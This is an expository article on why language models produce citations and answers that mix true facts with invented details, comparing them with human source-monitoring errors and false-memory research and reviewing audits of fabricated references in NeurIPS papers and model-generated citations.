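# Why language models mix true facts with invented details, and how such mixtures can be detected

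## What a partly true fabrication is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to questions and instructions with fluent text, some of which is false. Researchers usually use the word *hallucination* for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The best-known examples are complete inventions, such as court rulings that no court issued, but many hallucinations are only partly invented. They add false details to something real, for example by crediting a real author with the wrong title or a living novelist with a prize that somebody else won. Human memory makes similar errors, and several writers have borrowed terms from it to describe the errors of models.

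### A reference in the NeurIPS proceedings

In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a list of 100 faulty references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues compiled the list, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by running 4,841 papers through a citation checker and having people verify what it flagged. Fortune (2026) reported that at least three people had reviewed each paper before it was accepted.

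One of the 100 entries comes from *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, by Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), a study of how well models judge when to disclose personal information. The entry credits Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett with a paper called *MuSR* and places it at EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference.

The paper exists. *MuSR*, first released as a preprint (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), describes a test for language models made up of 756 reasoning problems set in short stories, some of them murder mysteries. The conference version (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2024) appeared the following year at ICLR, a different conference.

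An *anchor* is a true element in a false answer, such as a real person, title, place or date. An *invented detail* is a false or unfounded element that the model adds to an anchor.

| Element | In the NeurIPS reference | In the ICLR record | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *MuSR*, with its full subtitle | The same | Anchor |
| Authors | Sprague, Ye, Durrett | All three wrote the paper | Anchors |
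| Author | Kyle Richardson | Not an author | Invented detail |
| Authors | None | Kaj Bostrom, Swarat Chaudhuri | Omission |
| Venue | EMNLP | ICLR | Invented detail |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | Invented detail |

Each invented detail refers to something real. EMNLP is a real conference and Kyle Richardson is a real researcher, so someone who looked up each name separately would find them both. But Richardson did not write this paper, and EMNLP did not publish it. Similarly, 2023 is the correct year for the preprint but the wrong year for the conference paper that the entry purports to cite. Leaving out two authors adds no false detail, but a reader who sees four names and no "et al." will assume the paper had four authors, when it had five.

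A *blended fabrication* is an answer that contains at least one anchor and at least one invented detail, presented as belonging together. Other sources use different names for much the same thing. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "partial hallucination" for answers in which only some spans are false, and Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classifies the MuSR entry as "partial attribute corruption".

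Shmatko and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that a model wrote this entry, but nobody has established it. People misspell names, leave out page numbers and copy dead links, so the GPTZero criteria exclude such errors. Shmatko and colleagues say that dropping some authors while adding others is common in machine-generated references and rare in human ones. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells a detector. The entry combines the same true and false details whether or not a model wrote it.

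### Neighbouring kinds of error

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general definition available. It splits an answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that can be checked one at a time, and classes each as true, false or unknown against a chosen reference, which may be a source document, a database or the world at large. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and replies that Haruki Murakami won it for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize.

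One false claim is enough for the verdict, so the Murakami sentence gets the same label as a biography that is entirely false. To find blends, one has to check which claims are true and what role they play in the text.

A wholly invented answer has no anchor. Another entry in the GPTZero list credits J. Smith and A. Patel with an article on financial forecasting in the *International Journal of Financial Technology*, but neither the article nor the journal exists. A further entry credits John Smith and Jane Doe with a paper on avatars in a real *IEEE Transactions* journal, and Ansari still counts it as a total fabrication. Strictly, the journal is an anchor, but a weak one because it doesn't identify a particular paper. Ansari concedes that the line between partial and total fabrication can be ambiguous.

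A plain wrong answer makes a single false claim, as the model would have done if it had replied only "Haruki Murakami". The sentence about his novels makes the answer a mixture of true and false, because it gives the reader something accurate to recognise.

A text can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article about a firm whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and whose shares then dropped 8%. A summary that reports the revenue but says it "exceeded" expectations combines a real figure with a false comparison. A summary that gave the revenue and left out the shortfall would contain no false claims but would still leave a wrong impression, which checking each claim separately would not expose.

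Unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to believe a statement is false and intend someone else to believe it, a blended fabrication is defined only by its content. This is helpful because intent usually can't be determined. Ansari, for example, could not tell whether the NeurIPS references came from fraud, careless use of AI tools or honest mistakes.

### How a model produces text

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. For a question *q*, the probability of an answer made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is therefore a product:

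P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has begun a reference with the names Sprague and Ye, and the next word is "Kaj" with probability 0.5 and "Kyle" with probability 0.3 (the numbers are made up). The model will write "Kyle" in about three runs out of ten. It then adds a surname and continues the entry from whichever one it produced. After the word "In" it has to name a venue, and EMNLP is a likely one for a paper about language models. The model looks nothing up at any step, so it produces the correct title and the wrong conference in the same way.

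Because a language model chooses tokens partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

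The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, which in large models are many billions of numbers set during training. The training program feeds the model stretches of text from an enormous collection, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A fact in the training documents leaves small changes spread over a great many weights, which also carry traces of countless other facts, so the model has no separate record of who wrote MuSR.

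Ordinary training also keeps no separate record of which document a fact came from, though a model may learn to reproduce citations that appear in a document. When a model working from its weights alone cites a source for something it has just stated, it generates the citation the same way it generated the statement, by producing probable text.

Web search can provide a record of provenance outside the model's weights. The system sends a query to a search engine and places the text of the pages it finds in the model's input, before the answer. The model then uses this text when computing its probabilities, and the system can list the pages. But the model still generates text the same way, and nothing forces its output to agree with the pages. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the retrieved document describes Freedonia, the country in a Marx Brothers film, as fictional and without a capital,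 but the model's answer gives it a capital called Freedstadt. Someone therefore still has to check the answer, though search helps by supplying pages to check it against.

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu and colleagues trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With general-purpose chatbots, it came to mean roughly a confident falsehood about the world, though usage still varies. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

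A different objection to *hallucination* comes from psychiatry, where the word means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer *confabulation*, the clinical term for false memories that people report sincerely, as some patients with dementia or brain injury do. The term is appealing because they describe a confabulation as a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectation and context, which sounds much like the MuSR entry. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate of people with mental illness and doesn't imply malice.

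Smith and colleagues also hold that "confabulation" does not imply consciousness, but their own definition casts doubt on this. They define it as a false memory "not intended to deceive", a phrase that separates a confabulating patient from a liar only because the patient could have lied. The word also implies that there is a memory with a gap in it, and that some process should have caught the error but failed. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which favours the comparison, attributes human confabulation to breakdowns in source attribution, in the ordering of events in time, or in executive monitoring, and places these breakdowns "within a conscious system". A model whose training attached no sources to what it learned may have no such processes to break down. Whether it does needs to be tested by experiment, and the choice of word should not presuppose the answer.

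Another objection is practical. Machine-learning researchers have defined "confabulation" in conflicting ways, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for an error where the model never gives the right answer or expresses doubt, however the question, instructions or sampling settings are changed. Both definitions cover cases where a model gives a different wrong answer every time. The sotorasib error, however, is a confabulation only under the first definition. Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on some runs.

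*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) records proposals for other terms, such as "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the user rather than the machine, and "bullshit", in the philosophers' sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In a survey of researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that the term "hallucination" obscures the mechanism, which is next-token prediction. "Hallucination" is too well established to replace, and it does little harm when used only as a label. "Confabulation" is better kept for the human condition, if only so that we can compare people with models without assuming the result.

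### Scoring a detector

Studies of fabrication detection often report results as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, here a fabrication, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

If a detector scores two fabricated references 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones 0.6 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a fabricated reference with a genuine one. The fabricated reference scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

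Computing this number requires labelling each item as fabricated or genuine, which is awkward for blends. The MuSR entry as a whole is fabricated, for example, but its title is genuine. A detector's AUROC over whole answers measures a different ability from its AUROC over single claims, so a detector that scores well on whole answers may still be unable to find the false part.

Two questions recur in research on blended fabrications. The first is whether models produce them in anything like the way people do when they lose track of where a memory came from, which psychologists call a failure of source monitoring. The second is whether the true part of such an answer makes the false part harder to catch, and harder to correct once someone has believed it.

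## How human memory joins real and imagined details

*Source monitoring* is the process of working out where a memory came from, as when someone wonders whether she took her pills this morning or only thought about taking them. *Reality monitoring* is the part of this process that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the concept of reality monitoring in 1981, and in 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay made it part of a more general theory, the source-monitoring framework.

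### Memories without labels

The framework starts from the claim that a memory usually has no tag recording its origin. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, describe an event as a collection of features, such as people, colours, place, emotions and passing thoughts. Some of these features enter memory, and the person later recalls a few or many of them. The person then infers the memory's origin from the features they recall.

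Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer sense of time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them, which psychologists call *cognitive operations*. Meaning and emotion give further clues to a memory's source. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give the example of someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures, and so attributes it to radio rather than television.

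These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person who relies on vividness to tell them apart will sometimes be wrong. According to the framework, correct and mistaken judgements come from the same process.

If so, making imagination more like perception should produce more errors. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested this in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* with 24 students, who listened to an assistant say some words and imagined hearing or saying others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in a second assistant's voice, and a third in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. About three minutes later, the students took a surprise test in which they labeled each word as heard, imagined or new.

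| Voice used for imagined words | Imagined words called "imagined" | Imagined words called "heard" | Source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 79% | 12% | 0.89 |
| A second assistant's | 56% | 17% | 0.78 |
| The speaker's | 34% | 44% | 0.62 |

The source score is the share of recognised words, both heard and imagined, that a student assigned to the correct origin. Students who had imagined the speaker's voice attributed more of their imagined words to her than to themselves. The groups did not differ significantly in telling old words from new ones, but they did differ in how well they knew where the words came from. Each group had only seven to nine people, but a second experiment, in which 15 women imagined words in both voices, gave a similar result, with scores of 0.75 for their own voice and 0.64 for the speaker's.

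### Quick judgements and slower checks

People make most judgements about where a memory came from quickly and without deliberation. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they may reason more carefully, by searching for further memories or comparing what they remember with what they know. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time.

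The quick judgement fails when the remembered features don't point to one source, as with the speaker's voice. It also fails when the useful features were never stored with the event. People who divide their attention or concentrate on their own emotions during an event store less of the detail that would later identify the source. They also make more errors when they are short of time or apply lax standards while remembering.

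The slower check works largely by finding contradictions, so it is unlikely to catch a false detail that fits everything else the person knows. If Frank had been in town, the check would have missed the false memory of him at the party. People's beliefs about memory can also cause errors in the check. Garrison and colleagues describe an "it had to be you" effect, in which people assume they would remember thinking of something themselves, so when they have no such memory of an item, they attribute it to somebody else.

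This effect might suggest that people mistake imagination for perception more often than the reverse, and Garrison and colleagues found that pattern in 45 people. Participants saw or heard familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", or received the first word and supplied the second themselves. "Perceived" answers made up a larger share of the errors on supplied words than "imagined" answers did of the errors on perceived words. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference, because it measures source errors as a share of all errors. Participants seldom failed to recognise the words they had supplied, so those words produced few errors of other kinds, which raised the share of source errors.

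A much larger study found the opposite. In *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, Moseley, Aleman and colleagues (2021) tested 1,394 people at 11 sites and online. Participants saw 48 words on a screen, and either heard a recording of each word or imagined hearing it. They then judged whether each of those words, along with 24 new ones, was heard, imagined or new. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. On average, they labeled 6.26 heard words as imagined and 4.04 imagined words as heard.

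The direction of error therefore depends on the task. In Moseley and colleagues' version, a participant who forgot the recording but remembered the word on the screen had a memory much like one from an imagined trial. This may be why participants so often mistook heard words for imagined ones.

The same study tested the old idea that people who hallucinate are more prone to mistake their own thoughts for outside events. If so, participants who reported more hallucinatory experiences should have more often said they had heard words they had only imagined, but the correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). This result may not hold for patients with psychosis, for whom earlier work did find a link, but it is strong evidence that everyday source errors are not a mild form of hallucinating.

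### How real details attach to imagined events

People can also attach single features of one memory to another. Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies of objects that people had either perceived or imagined. People were more likely to claim they had perceived an imagined object if it looked like an object they had perceived or was related to one in meaning. The more perceived objects it resembled, the more often they made the mistake.

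Suppose someone has seen a tennis ball and imagined a lemon. Thinking back to the lemon also brings back the look of the ball. The person then takes the remembered colour, which came from the ball, as evidence that the lemon was there. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory* describes more generally how information from a studied item becomes active and people attribute it to a similar item. The process is known as feature importation, after Lyle and Johnson's paper *Importing perceived features into false memories*.

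Borrowed features can even cross from one sense to another. *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events* (Henkel, Franklin and Johnson, 2000) reports two experiments comparing events that people had only heard, only pictured, imagined both seeing and hearing, or pictured and really heard. People most often falsely remembered seeing an event when they had pictured it and really heard it, and imagining the sound did not have the same effect. So a person who hears a dog bark next door and pictures a spaniel may later remember seeing a spaniel, partly because the bark was real.

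Henkel and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they considered the possible sources of a memory or examined its features more carefully. False memories also differed in quality from true ones on average, and noticing these differences could help people tell them apart.

Researchers dispute what such error rates measure. A person who has forgotten where an item came from still has to answer, and may lean towards one answer when guessing. *Measuring memory for source* (1998) objects that Henkel and Franklin's main measure rests on an important assumption, and questions other parts of their analysis. *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* suggests that guessing can affect error rates. People got an item's source wrong more often when the item was easier to picture, but the analysis traced this to biased answering and found no evidence of poorer memory for the source.

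Guessing is a less likely explanation for the voice experiment. If imagining the speaker's voice had simply made students more willing to answer "heard", they should also have given that answer more often for new words. They gave it for 9% of new words, compared with 15% in the group that used their own voices.

In a *memory conjunction error*, a person combines parts of two real items into one that never occurred. Martin-Ordas and Smulders (2015), in *Merging of long-term memories in an insect*, give the example of someone who studies a list containing "inside" and "consult" and later recognises "insult". Both halves were on the list, much as every name in the faulty MuSR reference belonged to something real. People make similar errors with faces, names, who performed which action, and events from their own lives. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*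 reports that older adults generally make more conjunction errors, though results for words conflict.

These errors suggest that the brain can keep the parts of an experience but lose the connection between them. According to Johnson and Mitchell, brain imaging and studies of patients with amnesia indicate that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is central to forming these connections.

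### Associated words and suggested details

People can also supply the false item themselves without noticing. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with a missing word, in this case "sleep". When asked to recall the list straight afterwards, people produced the missing word 40% of the time. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, report higher rates of up to 50% for recall and 80% for recognition when people had to divide their attention while studying.

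The source-monitoring explanation is that "sleep" came to mind during the list and people later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. Some participants even said which voice had spoken it. If they took that voice from the words around it, this is another case of feature importation, with real sensory detail attached to a word they had only thought of.

In the *misinformation effect*, the false detail comes from someone else. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 1978. In the standard procedure, as Pérez-Mata and Diges describe it, participants see a traffic accident at a junction with a stop sign. Some then read an account or answer a question that mentions a yield sign, while a comparison group reads only about "a traffic sign" or the correct stop sign. Later, all participants are told to choose between the two signs based on what they originally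 saw. The misled participants choose the yield sign more often than the comparison group.

This choice alone doesn't prove that anyone remembers seeing a yield sign, because a participant who never noticed the original sign may trust the text. Researchers have added questions about confidence, source and the experience of remembering, but Pérez-Mata and Diges conclude that none of these measures reliably separates the true details from the suggested ones. People do tend to reject a blatantly wrong suggestion, though, when they cannot fit it into their memory of the event.

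Repeated suggestion can make people remember whole events that never happened. Experimenters ask a relative for true stories from the participant's childhood, add an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, and ask the participant about all of them over several weeks. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that about 15% of adults and 25% of children remember the false event in detail, and that these figures rise above 35% and 60% when participants also have to imagine it. In *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) put the usual figure at about 30%. People seldom form false memories of very strange events, because they have no related knowledge to build them from.

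Falsely claiming to have done something can also lead a person to mistake an imagined action for a real one. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* (Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues, 2022), 30 students performed some simple actions and only imagined others. Each student then had to claim ten times in a row to have performed one of the imagined actions, and deny ten times having performed one of the real ones. When the students later answered truthfully about which actions they had performed and which they had imagined, 16 said they had performed the action they had falsely claimed. None said they had only imagined the action they had denied. Each student claimed only one action and denied only one, so the rates are imprecise, but the difference between them is large. Repeating a claim may add sensory detail to an imagined action or just make it more familiar, and the experiment could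 not distinguish between these explanations.

### Confabulation in patients

Healthy people make all these errors. Patients who confabulate also report false memories, sometimes on a much larger scale. The 1995 chapter *Confabulation* calls this "honest lying" and separates fantastic confabulations, which are bizarre or contradict themselves, from commonplace ones, which are coherent and ordinary. A clinician can recognise a commonplace confabulation only by asking family and friends or by comparing it with what the patient has said on other occasions.

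Clinicians also distinguish provoked from spontaneous confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a response to a question that the patient cannot answer from memory. A spontaneous one comes without prompting, and patients sometimes act on it.

Researchers disagree about what causes confabulation. On the monitoring account, false material comes to mind and the patient fails to reject it. Johnson and Mitchell support this view with evidence that damage to frontal regions of the brain can cause confabulation, and that the same regions are active when healthy people judge where their memories came from. On retrieval accounts, the fault occurs earlier, when the patient searches memory with too vague a cue and brings back the wrong memory. On a temporal-confusion account, associated with Schnider and Ptak's 1999 work on spontaneous confabulation, the memory may be genuine but belong to another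 time. For example, a retired nurse who insists that she must leave for her shift may be remembering shifts she worked before she retired.

The accounts overlap, because a memory placed in the wrong time has a mistaken origin and so can also count as a source error. Garrison and colleagues suggest that both kinds of failure occur. A patient who cannot recognise a present thought as their own might produce a fantastic confabulation, while one who retrieves an old memory with too little information about its source might produce a confabulation based on real events. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) similarly proposed a single framework for confabulation and false recognition in healthy people.

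*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) offers a more direct test. In most earlier research, patients answered questions about their own lives. Here they judged statements of general knowledge, some of which contained a wrong name, such as the claim that Moses took the animals onto the Ark. Even healthy people who know the answer is Noah often accept that sentence. The wrong names varied in how close they were in meaning to the right ones, and some were unrelated.

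Every group mistakenly accepted related substitute names more often than unrelated ones. Patients accepted more related names than healthy controls did, whether or not they confabulated. Only the confabulating patients also accepted an unusual number of unrelated names.

These results favour the monitoring account. The statement was already in front of the patient, so choosing a good search cue mattered little, and facts about Noah are not events from the patient's own life whose dates could be confused. The results also suggest that a rough check, which would catch names unrelated to the story, fails specifically in confabulation, while finer checks also fail in other patients. The study cannot rule out temporal confusion as the cause of false stories about a patient's own past.

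### Gist without detail

The main rival to the source-monitoring framework is *fuzzy-trace theory*, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna. It holds that people store two separate traces of an event. A *verbatim* trace keeps exact details, such as a bank robber's red jacket, and a *gist* trace keeps the meaning, such as that someone robbed a bank. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people come to rely more on the gist and accept details that fit it. On this view, "sleep" feels familiar because it matches the meaning of the whole list, even to people who never thought of the word while listening.

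Both theories explain the word lists and the misinformation effect, so to compare them we need cases where their predictions differ, such as when sensory similarity changes but meaning stays the same. In the voice experiment, the words meant the same thing whichever voice the students imagined, so gist can't account for the difference between the groups, and fuzzy-trace theory would have to explain it through verbatim traces. Gist also doesn't easily explain why people can name the voice that supposedly said "sleep". The source-monitoring framework predicts both kinds of error.

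Testing memory after a delay is another way to compare the explanations. If memory for meaning lasts longer than memory for detail, false memories that fit the meaning should persist after accurate memory of the details is gone. The source-monitoring framework also predicts more errors as people forget the details that identify a memory's source, but it does not claim that memory for meaning lasts longer.

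Fuzzy-trace theory better explains why people accept origins for a memory that exclude one another. *Deep distortions in faces and places* gives the example of a witness who would place the same crime at a BP, Shell or ExxonMobil station, depending on which one the police asked about. Ordinary tests miss this because a witness who has said yes to BP will probably say no to Shell. The *conjoint recognition* method avoids the problem by varying the question from item to item. Suppose 60% of comparable witnesses say yes when asked only about BP, and 60% when asked only about Shell. These rates add up to 120%, so some witnesses would have accepted either station, even though the crime can't have happened at both. The gist, a robbery at a petrol station, fits every brand equally well. It is harder to see why someone who had inferred a single origin from the remembered details would accept either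 one.

Pérez-Mata and Diges object that fuzzy-trace theory cannot easily explain how an entirely false event becomes a memory, since a person who was never lost in a shopping centre has no gist of the event. The theory's supporters could reply that almost everyone has a general idea of getting lost and of shopping centres, and that people lack such an idea of the strange events they seldom accept.

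Some findings fit either theory. *Representation of shared surface information and false memory* traced false recognition of abstract shapes to memory for the features the shapes shared. The study comes from the fuzzy-trace tradition, but the paper accepts that similar features could equally have caused people to mistake the source of their memories. Otgaar and colleagues describe another theory, associative activation, in which activity spreads from one memory to related ones and brings to mind things that never happened.

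### Fact and fiction from one source

A person who remembers exactly where a detail came from may still not know whether it is true. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) point out that a novel can include the real president of the United States, and that a children's book can teach true facts through fantasy. They also cite an experiment in which people knew they were reading fiction but later came to believe a false statement from it, that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

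The cues used in reality monitoring don't help much in separating the real and fictional parts of a memory of a role-playing game, because the game takes place in the outside world and leaves as much sensory detail as other real events. A player may remember hiding in a forest and assassinating a king, although they really hid in the forest and only pretended to kill anyone.

Conversely, people can often tell fact from fiction without remembering the source. Almost everyone knows that unicorns are fictional, but few could say where they learned it. Gander and colleagues therefore propose that people use two mechanisms besides source monitoring. One is a direct association in memory between an item and the idea of fiction, which would explain the unicorn example. The other is reasoning about whether the content fits what one knows of the real world. This reasoning is slow and takes effort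 at the moment of remembering, and it fails when the invented detail is plausible.

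## What the fabrications are made of

Human memory errors usually keep something real, such as a voice, a colour or half of a word. To compare language models with people, it helps to know how many of the models' fabrications also keep something real and how many are pure invention. Fabricated references are the easiest to count this way, because a checker can look up each reference's title, authors, venue and year separately.

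### Two audits that disagree

According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), Walters and Wilder (2023) were the first to count the references that language models fabricate. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They classed 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's as entirely fabricated, but these references often mixed true and invented details by pairing real authors with titles that nobody had written.

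Naser's own audit is much larger. Naser asked ten models, mostly the smaller ones from each company, for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Working without web search, the models produced 69,557 citations. A program searched for each citation in three bibliographic databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100. Naser treated citations scoring below 80 as unverified. The unverified share ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

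| Naser's category | Score | Share of unverified citations | Share without "probable real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% | – |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31.0% | 74% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% | 14% |

The last column gives the rates recalculated without the "probable real" citations, because most of those refer to real papers. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it found 71. Without this group, 12,089 citations remain unverified, or 17% of the total, and the rates for individual models fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. About three quarters of these unverified citations are near misses, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and rarely invent them from nothing.

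The mix varies by model, however. Distant chimeras, which only loosely resemble a real paper, made up 37% of the unverified citations from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. These two models also had the lowest rates of unverified citations.

Ansari sorted the 100 faulty NeurIPS references, which came from 53 papers, by hand and reached nearly the opposite result. Ansari classed 66 of the references as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false fields. Another four attached a real identifier to the wrong paper. One of these credits five authors with "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" and gives a preprint number that belongs to a different paper by different people. Two of the remaining three contained placeholder text such as "Firstname Lastname", and the other credited a plausible but non-existent title to "Nanda,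 N.", possibly the researcher Neel Nanda.

GPTZero's sampling method probably raised the share of pure inventions. Its checker flags references it cannot find, so it is more likely to miss a real title with one wrong author than a title that doesn't exist. The references had also passed peer review, which may have removed some errors that experts would recognise. This effect is probably small, because the reviewers missed an author listed as "Firstname Lastname" and so can't have checked the references closely.

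Ansari did all the coding alone, so we can't tell how much the categories depend on the coder. The choice of category affects the count of blends, because some of the total fabrications contain anchors. Ansari gave every reference a primary and a secondary code, which guaranteed the paper's finding that all 100 references showed more than one kind of failure. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 have a plausible-sounding title as their secondary feature. The other 16 have a different secondary code, and at least one of them, a reference to a paper called "Mineclip", has a preprint number that belongs to a real but unrelated paper. If all 16 contain an anchor like this, blends make up 47 of the 100 references instead of 31.

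### How the scoring affects the count

The two studies also mean different things by resemblance. Ansari asked whether any field of a reference came from a real work. Naser's program computed a weighted score:

score = 60 × *T* + 20 × *A* + 20 × *Y*

Here *T* is the similarity of the titles, the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. *A* is the overlap between the author lists, and *Y* is the agreement between the years. All three run from 0 to 1. The venue does not affect the score.

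Three made-up references show how differently the two methods can treat the same error:

| Reference | Naser's score | Naser's category | Ansari's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and year, all authors false | 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 | Real | Partial attribute corruption |
| Real authors and year, title unlike any real one | At most 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 | Distant chimera or fabrication | Partial attribute corruption |
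| False authors, and an invented eight-word title that shares six words with a real eight-word title from the same year | 36 + 0 + 20 = 56 | Near miss | Total fabrication |

Naser's method therefore misses many blends. The MuSR entry would pass as real, because its title and year match the preprint. The method can also make a pure invention look like a distorted paper, because in a crowded field such as deep learning, an invented title will often share words with a real one by chance. Naser does not estimate how often this happens. Some near misses surely are corrupted titles, since *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, lists swapping a technical term in a real title as a typical error. But the 74% in the recalculated column measures resemblance to a real paper, not the share of blends.

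A smaller study checked its cases more carefully. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched the computing education literature for references with verifiably false details. They examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen of the 30 matched no publication at all. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author each. Seven of these also listed at least one correct author.

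One reference gives the correct title, conference and identifier for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but credits the paper to three well-known researchers who did not write it. Someone who followed the identifier would find the right paper and notice the error only by comparing the names.

The figure of 17 out of 30 has its own bias, because the two searches behind it covered different sets of references. Denny and colleagues found the real titles by looking for author mismatches among references that matched a record in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive. They looked for invented titles only among references that appeared to cite a computing education venue. The ratio between the two results is therefore not very informative. A reference with an invented title can still name a real author. Denny and colleagues give the example of a non-existent study of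 programming mistakes credited to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a co-author of their paper.

Blends thus make up at least three in ten of the false references in Ansari's sample and more than half of those that Denny and colleagues confirmed. Both figures would be higher if any real author or working identifier were enough to make a false reference a blend. Pure inventions are also common, and no study yet gives a reliable ratio of blends to pure inventions in the references models produce, before anyone has checked them.

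### Which fields go wrong

Counting errors field by field avoids some of these problems. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models generate about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics without web search. They checked the fields against a database and used a model with web access to settle unclear cases. Two experts who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 93% of them.

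In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three commercial models with web search: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete references.

| Field | Correct without search (Chen and colleagues, best model overall) | Correct with search (Rao and Callison-Burch, three models) |
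|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 91.1% |
| Venue | 38.6% | 87.6% |
| Title | 40.2% | 80.6% |
| Year | 40.6% | 88.3% |
| DOI (permanent identifier) | 53.5% | 75.5% |
| Every field checked | 8.0% | 50.9% |

The columns come from different tasks, so comparing them does not measure the benefit of search. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models part of the answer and counted the authors as correct as long as the first author's surname was right. Most of the title errors they found were small formatting differences.

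Chen and colleagues got the figures without search by asking Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 15 references at a time. About 40% of the references had the right title but only 8% were right in every field, so roughly 32% had a correct title and at least one error elsewhere. The DOI was right more often than the title, so at least 13% of the references had a DOI marked correct and a title marked wrong. These DOIs may be real but attached to the wrong papers, as in Ansari's four cases.

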